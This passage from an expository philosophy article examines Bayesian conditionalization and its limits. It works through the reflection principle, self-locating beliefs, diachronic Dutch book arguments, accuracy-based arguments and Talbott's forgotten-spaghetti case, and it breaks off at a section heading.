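# Can Bayesian conditionalization describe learners that forget, lose track of where they are, and think of new hypotheses?

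## What conditionalization says and what it assumes

Conditionalization is the standard rule in Bayesian epistemology for revising beliefs in response to evidence. Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree. For example, a person may be 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow, and less confident after checking the forecast. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

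Most Bayesians accept two core norms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out side by side. Probabilism governs credences at a single moment: they must obey the axioms of probability. No credence is negative, a proposition that is true in every possibility has credence 1, and where two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate credences. Conditionalization governs the passage from one moment to the next. When a person learns E, and E is everything she has learned, her new credence in any proposition A should equal her old credence in A given E:

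Cr_new(A) = Cr_old(A | E) = Cr_old(A and E) / Cr_old(E)

The formula works only if the old credence in E was above 0, because division by zero has no result.

Suppose someone rolls a fair die under a cup, and a believer gives each face a credence of 1/6. A friend peeks and truthfully reports that the number is even. The believer's old credence was 1/6 in "six and even" and 1/2 in "even", so the new credence in six is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

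She could reach the same result without the formula by ruling out the faces that the report excludes (one, three and five) and multiplying the probabilities of the others by a common factor, here 2, so that they add up to 1. Using the same factor for every remaining face is central to the rule, because the report "even" gives no reason to prefer six to four. Whether she thought them equally likely before the report or thought six twice as likely as four, she should still think so afterwards.

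The rule also explains why a surprising prediction that comes true is worth so much to a theory. If a hypothesis H logically implies E, then "H and E" is just H, and the new credence in H is the old credence in H divided by the old credence in E. The smaller the denominator, the bigger the jump. A physicist who gave general relativity a credence of 0.1 before the eclipse of 1919, and gave 0.2 to the bending of starlight that the theory predicted, would have come out of the eclipse at 0.5. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

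### Credences of 0 and 1

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius (2003), in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection*, bases his case against conditionalization on the picture of striking out and scaling up. If a believer only ever does this, her credences can only narrow, in the sense that the set of possibilities with any credence can never grow. Arntzenius argues that rational people's credences sometimes "become more spread out as time progresses", but conditionalization can't spread credence to new possibilities. It can still make a believer's credences more even across the possibilities that remain. For example, someone who is 90% sure that a loaded die landed on one, with 2% on each other face, will have 20% on each of the other five after learning that it did not land on one.

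Conditionalization can never change a credence of 1 or 0. If the old credence in A is 1, then "A and E" has the same credence as E, so the ratio is 1 again, whatever E is. If the old credence in A is 0, then "A and E" also has credence 0, and so does the ratio. Since learning E raises the credence in E itself to 1, every piece of evidence becomes permanently certain. The believer who heard "even" must still be certain of it decades later. If she then lifts the cup and sees a five, the formula can't be applied, because it would divide by her credence in "five", which is already 0.

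Evidence is often less clear-cut than a truthful report. Richard Jeffrey's example, from 1965, is a gambler who looks at a heavily clouded sky and becomes more confident, though not certain, that the racecourse will be muddy. Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. Experience moves the credence in E to some new value e, and the rest follows:

Cr_new(A) = e × Cr_old(A | E) + (1 − e) × Cr_old(A | not E)

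If the believer glimpses the die in poor light and her credence in "even" rises to 0.8, her credence in six becomes 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27, and her credence in one falls to 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.07. When e = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary conditionalization. Jeffrey conditionalization allows later revision, since a better look at the die can lower her credence in "even", but it cannot raise a credence of 0. A proposition with credence 0 also has credence 0 given E and given not-E (as long as both had credence above 0), and any weighted average of two zeros is zero. By the same reasoning, a credence of 1 stays at 1.

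Jeffrey's rule has its own weakness, which Jonathan Weisberg illustrated with a jelly bean. A person sees a bean that looks red and becomes more confident that it is red. If she then learns that the lighting is deceptive, she should lose some of that confidence. But before she looked, she considered the lighting irrelevant to the bean's colour, and Jeffrey's rule preserves that irrelevance when she updates. The rule therefore wrongly implies that learning about the lighting should not change her confidence. It assumes that she has correctly identified what her experience bears on.

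### The reflection principle

Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, proposed in 1984, requires a believer to defer to her future credences. On the supposition that her later credence in A will be r, her present credence in A must be r. Her present credence in A must therefore equal the average of the credences she might later have in A, each weighted by how likely she thinks she is to have it.

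The die shows why someone who conditionalizes will usually meet this standard. Before the friend peeks, she has credence 1/2 that she will hear "even" and 1/2 that she will hear "odd". Her credence in six will be 1/3 after "even" and 0 after "odd". The average is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/6, which is her current credence, so she expects her credence to change but expects no change on average. The same holds in general. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the things she might learn, exactly one of which is true. Multiplying each Cr(A | Eᵢ) by Cr(Eᵢ) gives Cr(A and Eᵢ), and these add up to Cr(A). If she could foresee that the evidence would raise her credence on average, she would have a reason to raise it now.

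The proof also assumes that the believer is sure she will conditionalize, and on something true. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, makes this condition explicit and proposes a modified principle for people who are not quite sure it holds. A woman who knows that tonight's medicine will leave her convinced that the die shows six should not be convinced of it this afternoon. Even if she has always conditionalized perfectly, she can be right to distrust the credence she foresees. Only a believer who expects to follow the rule is bound to expect no change in her credence.

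### Clocks and centred worlds

So far every proposition has been about how the die landed, and its truth doesn't change over time. The truth of many ordinary beliefs does change. Suppose a professor has a department meeting at noon. At half past eleven he looks at his office clock and is certain that it is not yet noon. Half an hour later the clock strikes, he thinks "it starts now", and he gets up. His credence in "it is noon" has gone from 0 to 1, and his credence in "it is not noon" has gone from 1 to 0. Conditionalization forbids both changes, even though he has forgotten nothing and has only kept track of the time.

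Putting a date on the professor's belief, so that "it is noon" becomes a statement about noon on that particular Tuesday, would not explain why he got up. John Perry, who devised the example (without the clock), pointed out that the professor believed all along that the meeting begins at noon on that day, yet he stayed in his chair. He got up because he came to believe something about where in the day he was. Philosophers call this a self-locating belief, meaning a belief about who, where or when one is. Meacham (2008) contrasts such beliefs with beliefs about what the world is like. David Lewis gave an extreme example of the contrast, in which two gods know every fact about the world they inhabit, but neither knows whether he is the god on the tallest mountain or the one on the coldest.

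Lewis's remedy was to assign credences to centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a time and an individual in it, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. "The meeting begins at noon" has the same truth value at every centre of the professor's world, but "It is noon" is true at some centres and false at others, and the professor moves from one centre to the next as the morning passes. In 1979 Lewis thought that this would change "very little" in decision theory, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), he later conceded in a footnote that it took more work than that. The difficulty is with updating, because conditionalization suits an inquirer who is learning about something fixed, such as the atomic number of lead, and the time of day changes. Jeffrey's version has the same problem, as Namjoong Kim showed in 2009.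 Some philosophers reject Lewis's centred worlds and represent self-locating beliefs differently, but according to the same entry, there is general agreement that both rules need amending or supplementing on any of these accounts.

### Four assumptions

The professor's case violates the rule's assumption that the propositions a learner believes do not change truth value with time or place. The rule has three other assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

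Conditionalization assumes that the learner keeps her evidence. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* distinguishes two readings of the rule, and the assumption enters differently in each. On the sequential reading, the rule links the learner's credences just before she gets a new piece of evidence to her credences just after. On the interval reading, it links her credences at any earlier moment to those at any later one, with E standing for everything she learned in between. The two readings agree for a learner who has a perfect memory and makes no mistakes in updating. Forgetting is a problem for both. It brings no new evidence, so on the sequential reading her credences should not change, assuming, as Bayesians usually do, that credences stay the same without new evidence. On the interval reading, her credences should still reflect evidence that she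 no longer has.

Conditionalization also requires the list of possibilities to stay the same. The believer with the die divided her credence among six faces. If she lifts the cup and finds the die leaning on its edge against a book, she sees an outcome to which she had never given a credence, not even 0. The formula calculates new credences from old ones, so it cannot determine how much credence the new possibility should get, or which of the old possibilities should lose some.

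The learner also has to be able to tell what she has learned and then carry out the update. Telling what she has learned can be hard. Michael Titelbaum describes a writer, hard at work since Wednesday noon, who looks up to find it dark and cannot say whether it is Wednesday evening or early on Thursday. "I still have two more sections to go," she thinks. She has learned something about either Wednesday evening or Thursday morning, depending on which it is, but she cannot tell which to put into the formula. It is not obvious that she should settle for putting in "one or the other".

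Carrying out the update is hard even for someone who is certain of her evidence. Her credences must be exact numbers that are fully consistent with one another, and she must give credence 1 to every logical truth, including those nobody has proved. A learner with little memory or little time to calculate will fall short of these requirements even if she has made no mistake about the world.

### Describing, binding and idealizing

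When a learner departs from conditionalization, we can ask whether the rule describes what real learners do, whether it binds them, so that a departure is a fault, and whether it is an ideal that they approximate and perhaps ought to approach. An answer to one of these questions need not settle the others.

We can test whether the rule describes people by measuring a person's credences before and after she learns something, then comparing her new credences with those the formula gives. For example, someone who hears "even" and moves her credence in six to 0.3 is much closer to the formula's value than someone who moves it to 0.5.

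The usual objection to saying that conditionalization binds people is that "ought" implies "can", and no human being can fully comply with it. The force of this objection depends on what the rule governs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a norm for acts, which requires people to actually change their credences by conditionalization, from a norm for plans, which requires anyone who has a plan for learning E to plan to conditionalize on E. The main arguments for the rule, from betting and from accuracy, support only the norm for plans. Someone who forms the right plan on Monday but, through no fault of her own, cannot follow it on Friday has not violated that norm. However, the norm leaves open whether she ought to stick to a plan once she has it.

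Treating the rule as an ideal is the most comfortable position, and Meacham considers it reasonable, but he also shows a problem with it. Suppose the believer hears "even" and mistakenly assigns credence 1/2 to six and 1/4 each to two and four. Then she learns that the number is not two. If she conditionalizes from her mistaken credences, her credence in six becomes 2/3. If she goes back to her original credences and conditionalizes on everything she has learned, it becomes 1/2, which is surely the right answer. The sequential reading, taken strictly, requires 2/3. The interval reading requires both answers at once. A looser reading forbids only the combination of her old credences, her evidence and a new credence that does not match them. She can then comply by moving to 2/3 or by never having made the mistake, but it is too late for the second.

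One can defend conditionalization by pointing out that an ideal believer would not have blundered in the first place, but the woman with the die still has to settle on a credence. Someone who has forgotten her evidence or lost track of the day also has to decide what to think, even though an ideal believer who remembered everything and always knew the time would never be in her position. This is partly why Meacham and others have looked for a replacement rule that requires less of the believer's past.

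## A bookmaker against a believer who updates differently

The best-known argument for planning to conditionalize involves a series of bets. David Lewis devised it, but Paul Teller published it first, in 1973, crediting Lewis. Lewis's own version came out in 1999. The argument builds on an older one for the probability axioms, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s.

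Both arguments treat a credence as a price. Someone with credence 0.6 in a claim regards $0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and she will buy or sell the ticket at that price. Some combinations of prices guarantee a loss. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives the example of Alan, who has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and credence 0.5 that not all of them are. He will pay £0.60 for a £1 ticket on the first claim and £0.50 for a £1 ticket on the second. Exactly one of the tickets will pay out, so he spends £1.10 to get £1 back.

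Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Alan's two credences clash at a single moment, but Lewis showed that a bookmaker can also guarantee a loss for someone whose credences are coherent at every moment, if she plans to update them by a rule other than conditionalization. Bets of this kind, placed at different times, are called a diachronic Dutch book, or Dutch strategy.

### Three bets on a football team

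*Handout for Phil 4300* explains the argument with an example from American football. Suppose a fan has credence 0.5 that her team will win the semi-final (E) and credence 0.3 that it will win the final (H). The team cannot win the final without winning the semi-final, so her credence in "H and E" is also 0.3, and her credence in H given E is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. If she conditionalizes when the team wins the semi-final, her credence in H will rise to 0.6. But she has announced that it will rise only to 0.5, perhaps because she thinks of every final as a coin toss.

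A bookmaker who has heard the announcement can make money from her without knowing anything about football. Before the semi-final, he sells her a conditional bet for $0.60. It pays $1 if the team wins the final, and he refunds the $0.60 if the team loses the semi-final. He also sells her, for $0.05, a side bet that pays $0.10 if the team wins the semi-final. Both prices are fair by her credences. If the team wins the semi-final, he offers to buy back the conditional bet for $0.50. Her credence in H is now 0.5, as she said it would be, so she accepts.

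| | Team wins the semi-final | Team loses the semi-final |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet on the final | −$0.60 | $0 (refund) |
| Side bet on the semi-final | +$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Sale of the ticket | +$0.50 | no sale |
| Total | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

She loses $0.05 whether or not the team reaches the final, and if it does, the result of the final doesn't change her loss. In general, the loss is the gap between her conditional credence and her announced credence, multiplied by her credence in E, which here is (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.5. The bookmaker can exploit any gap, however small. If she had announced a move to 0.7, the bookmaker would buy the conditional bet from her at $0.60 and sell it back at $0.70, leaving the side bet as it is.

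The side bet ensures that she loses money whether the team wins or loses the semi-final. Without it, she would lose $0.10 if the team won and nothing if it lost. The handout uses a smaller side bet, which costs $0.03 and pays $0.06, so she loses $0.07 if the team wins and $0.03 if it loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* builds the conditional bet from two ordinary tickets, so the conditional bet is only a convenience. With the fan's credences, one ticket would pay $1 if the team wins both matches, and the other would pay $0.60 if it loses the semi-final. Each costs her $0.30.

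Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that a believer who sees the later bet coming will turn down the earlier ones. Briggs finds a reply that Brian Skyrms gave in 1993 compelling. Alan Hájek has pointed out, about the older argument, that credences which expose someone to a sure loss expose her equally to a sure gain, since the bookmaker could take the other side of every bet. These would be good objections if the argument were a warning about money.

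On a popular reading, which Skyrms traces to Ramsey, the loss is only a symptom of an inconsistency. Before the semi-final, the fan thinks a ticket on the final is worth $0.60 if the team gets there. She also plans to sell the ticket for $0.50 if that happens, though she expects to learn nothing else that would lower its value. She can see this inconsistency in advance. If she also knows the bookmaker's plan, she knows at each bet that it belongs to a losing set, which makes the series an explicit Dutch strategy.

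### Believers who are safe

Skyrms proved in 1987 that no strategy of this kind can guarantee a loss for a believer whose credences obey the probability axioms and who plans to conditionalize on whichever of the possible pieces of evidence she receives. The argument needs this result, because a sure loss would be no reason to conditionalize if people who conditionalize faced one too.

This is because she accepts only bets with an expected value of at least zero. Before the semi-final she calculates that value from her present credences, and after a win or a defeat she would use her present credences given that result. The value she now expects from the later bets is the average of their values after a win and after a defeat, weighted by her credences in each result, so it is also at least zero. The whole series therefore has an expected value of at least zero by her present credences, whereas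 a series that was certain to lose money would have a negative expected value. In the example, a fan who planned to move to 0.6 would want $0.60 for her ticket, and the bookmaker would make nothing on the resale.

Lewis and Skyrms both assumed that whatever the believer learns is true. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, shows that Lewis's bets guarantee the believer a loss only under this assumption. Suppose the fan and the bookmaker both mishear the radio and become certain that the team has won, when it has lost. She sells him a ticket on the final for $0.50. When the truth comes out, she gets her refund on the conditional bet and loses $0.05 on the side bet. She keeps the $0.50 because the team can't win a final it isn't in, so she ends up $0.45 better off.

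Rescorla fixes this by making the last bet conditional too. Whatever he and she now believe, the bookmaker offers to buy a ticket on the final for $0.50, which she must return if the team lost the semi-final. If she is certain that the team won, she considers the price fair. If she is certain that it lost, she expects to return the money and has no reason to refuse. She now loses $0.05 overall, whether the team won or lost and whichever she believes. Rescorla also proves the converse, that nobody can construct such a set of bets against someone who obeys the axioms and conditionalizes. In other work he extended Skyrms's theorem to bookmakers who offer infinitely many bets, and to many cases in which E had a prior credence of 0. For those cases he needed a definition of conditional probability that does not divide by the credence in E.

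These results make the argument much more robust, since people do misread instruments and mishear radios. But the argument still requires, among other things, that the believer become certain of exactly one item on a list she had in advance.

### What the bookmaker has to know

The fan loses because she has a rule and the bookmaker knows it. Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that without a commitment to such a rule, no strategy guarantees the bookmaker a profit. If she had meant to roll a die after the semi-final and set her credence by the result, he could not have known whether to sell her the conditional bet or buy it from her. Gallow confirms in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that people who pick their new credences at random avoid a guaranteed loss, and according to the handout, so does someone who keeps her rule secret. If she announces a rule but might not follow it,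 the bookmaker can sometimes protect himself with another side bet, which he wins if she breaks the rule, but only if she has a definite credence that she will keep it. Oddly, the most erratic believers are the safest, which suggests that the argument misses some of what is wrong with updating badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes only that one should not plan to move to a fixed credence that differs from the conditional one.

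The bookmaker's knowledge must also be limited. He may know how the believer would respond to each thing she might learn, but not which of those things she will learn. Mahtani describes someone whose credence that the cricket will be cancelled rises from 0.5 in the morning to 0.75 by lunchtime because dark clouds have gathered. A bookmaker who could foresee this change would buy a £1 ticket on cancellation from her in the morning for £0.50 and sell it back to her at lunchtime for £0.75. She would be certain to lose £0.25, though she has done nothing wrong. If losing to such a bookmaker showed incoherence, everyone who ever learned anything would be incoherent. Christopher Hitchcock placed a similar limit on the bookmaker's knowledge when he applied bets of this kind to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who cannot tell what day it is.

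The least obvious requirement is that the things she might learn must exclude one another and cover every possibility, as "the team won" and "the team lost" do. Gallow shows what happens when they overlap, using an experiment in which the subject will enter a room containing a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. A truthful friend tells her that she will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere. Suppose that she has credence 1/3 in each of the three possibilities. If she learns that the object is green and conditionalizes, she rules out the blue sphere. If she learns that it is a sphere, she rules out the green cube. Either way, her credence in the green sphere rises to 1/2. A bookmaker can therefore buy from her, for $0.33, a ticket that pays $1 if the object is a green sphere, and sell it back for $0.50 after she has been in the room, so she is certain to lose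 $0.17 even though she conditionalizes.

One could object that she will also notice how she found out. "I saw that it was green" and "I felt that it was a sphere" do exclude each other, and if she conditionalizes on whichever is true, the bookmaker is no longer guaranteed a profit. Matthias Hild and Miriam Schoenfield both recommend conditionalizing on the fact that one has learned E, instead of on E. Gallow answers that people can respond to evidence without being able to tell that they have it, much as someone can get a headache from an ingredient without knowing that she has eaten it. Timothy Williamson has argued that this happens whenever perception is inexact. Lewis avoided the problem by applying his argument only to "a severely idealized, superhuman subject who runs no risk of mistaking his evidence".

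Gallow thinks the overlapping cases do more than limit the argument's scope. Conditionalization, as usually stated, depends only on the person's old credences and what she in fact learned. Yet if a sure loss is always a sign of irrationality, the right response to "it is green" also depends on what else the friend said she might have learned. If the alternative was "it is blue", her credence in the green sphere should go to 1/2 when she learns "it is green". But if the alternative was "it is a sphere", she cannot move to 1/2 whichever of the two she learns without exposing herself to a sure loss. A defender can restrict the rule to lists of exclusive alternatives, which would cover football results and the readings of a reliable instrument. It is much less clear that the restricted rule covers the writer who looks up from her work and cannot tell which day she has learned something about,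 or anyone who learns something she had never thought of learning.

### Two selves and two people

David Christensen argued in 1991 that the sure loss does not show that the believer is irrational, even if she has a plan, the bookmaker knows it and the alternatives are exclusive. Two people who disagree can also suffer a sure loss between them. If Ann has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and Ben has credence 0.5, a bookmaker can buy a $1 ticket on rain from Ben for $0.50 and sell one to Ann for $0.60. He makes $0.10 whether or not it rains. We don't conclude that Ann or Ben is irrational, or that they must agree. Christensen saw no reason to be stricter about one person's beliefs on Monday and on Friday. He thought it was a fault to hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time, but that someone who believes a thing and later believes its opposite may simply have changed her mind.

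Briggs replies that a person's earlier and later selves ought to fit together better than two strangers do. People use their beliefs to draw conclusions and make plans, which they couldn't do if each day's credences were unrelated to the previous day's. They can still change their minds, but not by following a policy that makes no sense given their current beliefs. Briggs considers conditionalization "strong enough to constrain agents, but not strong enough to paralyze them".

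A person's earlier and later selves share their money, while Ann and Ben keep theirs separate. Sharing money gives the person a reason to be careful with it, as it would a couple with a joint account, but it does not show that the person's or the couple's beliefs are at fault.

A better reply is that the fan's conflict lies within a single self. On the day of her announcement she has both a credence of 0.6 in H given E and a plan to adopt 0.5 if E turns out to be true, whereas Ann has no plan for what Ben will think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy locates the tension in the same place, but adds that it is less like an ordinary inconsistency than the one in Alan's credences about whales, because 0.5 is a credence the fan will have, not one she already has. The reply seems to be enough to answer Christensen when the fan has a plan. If she has no plan and just finds herself at 0.5 after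 the semi-final, his comparison with two people still stands, because no bookmaker could have known beforehand which bets to offer her.

### The same bets against the reflection principle

Another reason for Christensen's doubts was that van Fraassen had used bets almost identical to Lewis's to defend the reflection principle. Mahtani's example of someone who violates this principle is Delia, who early in the evening has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She has credence 0.2 that by 10pm she will be drunk and her credence that they are healthy will be 0.9. She does not regard this as evidence about kebabs, so supposing it happens, her credence that they are healthy is still 0.7 rather than the 0.9 that reflection requires.

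The bookmaker sells her, for £0.04, a ticket that pays £0.20 if her credence at 10pm is 0.9. He also buys from her, for £0.70, a £1 ticket on kebabs being healthy, and they agree to cancel this sale unless her credence reaches 0.9. If it does, he sells the ticket back to her at 10pm for £0.90. In that case she makes £0.16 on the bet about herself and loses £0.20 on the kebab ticket, a net loss of £0.04. If her credence does not reach 0.9, she loses the £0.04 she paid for the first ticket, so her loss is the same whatever happens.

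If a sure loss shows that a believer is irrational, then Delia should already defer to the credence she might have when drunk, which almost nobody accepts. Briggs collects similar cases, several of them from other philosophers. In one of Briggs's own, an agnostic is considering enrolling at a university whose professors will very probably turn her into a believer in God. She should not treat her enrolment as evidence that God exists. The bets against these people work in the same way as the bets against the football fan, so the argument for conditionalization seems to prove too much.

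Some philosophers accept the result but interpret it less strictly. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock treat reflection as a description of a mildly idealized person who never expects to err in one direction more than the other. Simon Huttegger holds that reflection is an ideal of consistency, but that departing from it can be most reasonable in bad circumstances such as Delia's. Others have looked for a difference between the two sets of bets.

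Briggs proposes a "suppositional test" for whether a Dutch book reveals incoherence. A set of bets is a Dutch book if it loses money in every possible world in which the believer has the credences that make her accept it. It reveals incoherence only if it also loses money in every world where her credences are different and she would have turned the bets down. The three bets that Delia makes if she gets drunk can make money in a world where her credence stays at 0.7. There she loses £0.04 on the bet about herself, the conditional sale lapses, and the ticket she bought for £0.90 pays £1 if kebabs are healthy, which leaves her £0.06 ahead. Her bets therefore reveal only what Briggs calls self-doubt, which is no fault in someone who has grounds for it. The fan's bets are about football, not her own credences, and according to Briggs they lose money in every world, so she is incoherent.

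Mahtani has two objections to the test. The first is that the fan also avoids a sure loss if we consider every world. In a world where the team lost the semi-final, the same three bets leave her $0.45 ahead, as they did when she misheard the radio. Briggs prevents this by counting only worlds in which the believer's new evidence is true. Mahtani's second objection, made in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012), is that the test is then too harsh on some people who merely doubt themselves. Suppose that Delia will notice at 10pm exactly how confident she is. Her evidence will then include the fact that her credence is 0.9, so only worlds where this is true count. That excludes the worlds in which she came out ahead, so she is now incoherent by the test, although she is no less sensible than before. The paper concluded that nobody had justified keeping Lewis's argument while dismissing van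 Fraassen's, and that both should be rejected.

By 2015 Mahtani had proposed instead that a set of bets shows incoherence only if it loses money however we interpret the non-logical words in it. Alan loses money whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean, because he holds one bet on a sentence and another on its negation. Delia's loss depends on the meaning of "credence". If the word stood for half the value it does now, the bookmaker could no longer match his sale at 10pm to the conditional bet, and she might make a profit. Mahtani leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization passes this test, because that depends on whether the bookmaker may know how the believer would respond to evidence if she had also forgotten something in the meantime. Rescorla agrees with Mahtani about reflection but rejects her method, arguing that people bet on what a sentence says rather than on a string of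 words, so a bet on the same words with a different meaning is a different bet.

His own explanation is that van Fraassen's bookmaker must know for certain what Delia's credence is at 10pm. If the bookmaker wrongly thinks it is not 0.9, he will not sell her the last ticket. She then collects £0.16 on the bet about herself, and if kebabs are unhealthy she keeps the £0.70 as well. Requiring the bookmaker to know only what Delia knows does not help, because people can be wrong about their own credences too. Rescorla's repaired version of Lewis's argument allows for such mistakes, and the fan still loses. His converse theorem also implies that someone who obeys the axioms and conditionalizes is safe even if she violates reflection. He grants that there may be a sound argument against a believer who knows her own credences perfectly and rules out any error about them, but he doubts that such a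 believer exists.

This is the most convincing of the proposals, because it applies one standard of fallibility to both arguments. It still seems strange that whether Delia is at fault should depend on whether anyone could misread her credence. A simpler difference is that the fan can remove the conflict by changing her plan, whereas Delia is only forecasting her credences and can't decide to have sober ones at 10pm, though she can leave her money at home to avoid betting. Richard Pettigrew similarly thinks the fault exposed by van Fraassen's bets is departing from conditionalization, not violating reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who violate reflection are vulnerable to the bets whether or not they have adopted any rule for updating, and it says a satisfactory dividing line has yet to be found.

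### Expected accuracy

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace published an argument for conditionalization in 2006 that doesn't involve a bookmaker. They assumed that a believer wants her credences to be close to the truth. A common measure of closeness is squared error, which gives a credence of x in H an error of (1 − x)² if H is true and x² if H is false. Greaves and Wallace asked which plan for responding to evidence has the lowest expected error, calculated with the credences the believer has when she makes the plan.

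For the fan, the credence in H given E is 0.6, so if she plans to adopt x on learning that the team has won the semi-final, her expected squared error in that event is

0.6 × (1 − x)² + 0.4 × x² = 0.24 + (x − 0.6)²

The expected error is 0.24 at x = 0.6 and 0.25 at x = 0.5, and it is lowest at 0.6. If the team loses the semi-final, she will know that it can't win the final, and a credence of 0 will have no error. Since she gives each semi-final result a credence of 0.5, conditionalizing has an overall expected error of 0.12, and her announced plan has 0.125. Ignoring the semi-final and staying at 0.3 has an expected error of 0.21. Her announced plan is only slightly worse than conditionalizing, but she can see before the match that it is worse.

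The argument depends on how error is measured. If the fan measured error by plain distance from the truth, without squaring, the expected error after a win would be 0.6 × (1 − x) + 0.4 × x, which is lowest when x is 1. She would then plan to become certain of victory in the final after a win in the semi-final. Greaves and Wallace's result holds for measures on which every set of probabilities has a lower expected error, calculated with those same probabilities, than any alternative. Squared error has this property, unlike plain distance. Someone who doubts that all reasonable measures have it can resist the argument, though it is hard to defend a measure on which a person who gives H a probability of 0.6 should become certain of it.

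The accuracy argument has much in common with the betting argument. Greaves and Wallace also assumed that the believer will learn exactly one item from a list of exclusive alternatives, and where the alternatives overlap, Schoenfield's version favours conditionalizing on the fact that one has learned E. But the accuracy argument avoids several objections to the betting argument. It does not depend on whether the fan would accept the bets or whether the bookmaker knows her rule, and its defenders do not have to explain why losing money should count against a belief.

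### After the semi-final

Both arguments support a plan, and neither shows that the fan must move to 0.6 once the team has won.

Suppose she gives up her announcement and plans to conditionalize, but her credence after the match is still 0.5. By her present credences, staying at 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while moving to the planned 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36, or 0.26. She therefore expects to be less accurate if she returns to the plan. The betting argument gives her no reason to return to it either. If she has bought no tickets, she has nothing to lose by staying at 0.5, and if she holds a ticket on the final, she now considers $0.50 a fair price for it. She can see that her earlier self would have disapproved, but only because of a credence she no longer has.

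Briggs's remarks about planning suggest one answer, that a person who regularly abandons her plans cannot usefully make any. This is a good reason to be reliable in general, but a weaker reason to return to 0.6 in a particular case, and no reason at all for a believer whose memory is too limited to carry out the plan. Another answer is that the fan still has the evidence behind her original credences, and that this evidence, together with the result of the semi-final, supports 0.6 today just as it did when she considered that result in advance. On this answer, the plan itself does not bind her. Her credence should depend on the evidence she has now, which may not include everything she had when she made the plan.

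## A dinner forgotten after a year

People often lose evidence, mostly by forgetting it. Talbott (1991), in *Two principles of Bayesian epistemology*, used a forgotten meal as a counterexample to both conditionalization and reflection. A man eating spaghetti for dinner is certain that he is eating it, and he expects to remember nothing about the meal in a year. A year later he has forgotten it, as he expected, but he knows that he eats spaghetti about one evening in ten, so his credence that he ate it on that date is 0.1.

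Each credence seems right when he has it. At the table he can see and taste the spaghetti, and a year later he can reason only from his general habits.

### What the two principles require

Let S be the claim that he eats spaghetti on that date. At dinner his credence in S is 1, and conditionalization can never lower a credence of 1. So his credence in S should still be 1 a year later, whatever he has learned in between.

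It barely helps to reply that nobody should be completely certain of anything, even the food on his plate. Suppose the diner's credence that he is eating spaghetti is 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1, and that it later falls to 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9. To make that change by conditionalizing, he would have to learn something 891 times as probable if he had eaten another dish as if he had eaten spaghetti. An ordinary year brings no such evidence. Finding that he can't remember the meal is no evidence either way, because he expected to forget it whatever he ate.

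Reflection goes wrong at the other end of the year. Suppose that at dinner he is 95% sure that he will forget the meal and have credence 0.1 in S, and 5% sure that he will remember it and have credence 1. Reflection then sets his present credence in S at the weighted average:

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

So he should seriously doubt that he is eating spaghetti while he has a forkful of it in his mouth.

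In another of Talbott's cases, a man expects that after an evening of drinking he will be confident of something he now has good reason to doubt, such as that he can still drive safely. He violates reflection, as Delia did with her kebabs. A defender of the principle can answer that it was meant only for people who expect their later credences to be rational, which this man does not. That answer doesn't cover the spaghetti case, because a year later the diner's evidence supports a credence of 0.1, and a much higher one would be unreasonable. The defender has to make a separate exception for people who expect to lose evidence.

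Some philosophers conclude that anyone who forgets violates conditionalization. Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, disagrees. He thinks the rule should apply only when someone becomes certain of E and all the other changes in her credences result from that new certainty. She must then conditionalize on E. The man's credence in S fell because he lost a memory, so the rule doesn't apply and he hasn't broken it. Rescorla accepts that his view is incompatible with the claim that conditionalizing is the only rational way to change one's credences. His reply seems right, but it doesn't help the man decide what to think about his dinner.

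### Forgetting and logical mistakes

A different defence treats conditionalization as an ideal. Bayesians already require credence 1 in every logical truth, a standard known as logical omniscience. Nobody meets this standard, but many philosophers think it is still worth trying to approximate. Perfect memory could be a standard of the same kind.

Talbott rejected the comparison. Someone who doubts a theorem may already believe the axioms that imply it. She could derive the theorem with enough time and care, and until she does, her credences conflict with one another. Nothing in the forgetter's present state contains the lost fact, so he can't recover it however long he thinks, and his credence of 0.1 in having eaten spaghetti doesn't conflict with anything else he believes.

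He also has no obvious way to get closer to the ideal. He would have to raise his credence in the dish he ate and lower his credence in the others, but he doesn't know which dish that was. Becoming certain that it was spaghetti would look like a bad idea to him, because raising his credence from 0.1 to 1 would increase his expected squared error, calculated with his present credence, from 0.09 to 0.9. A better memory would make him better informed, as better eyesight would, but neither a poor memory nor poor eyesight is a mistake in reasoning.

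In *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, Spohn (2017) similarly holds that forgetting is neither rational nor irrational, because it just happens to us. People can train their memories or write things down, but they don't choose what to forget. On this view, we can still assess how someone's other beliefs adjust to the loss.

### Buying at 95 cents and selling at 10

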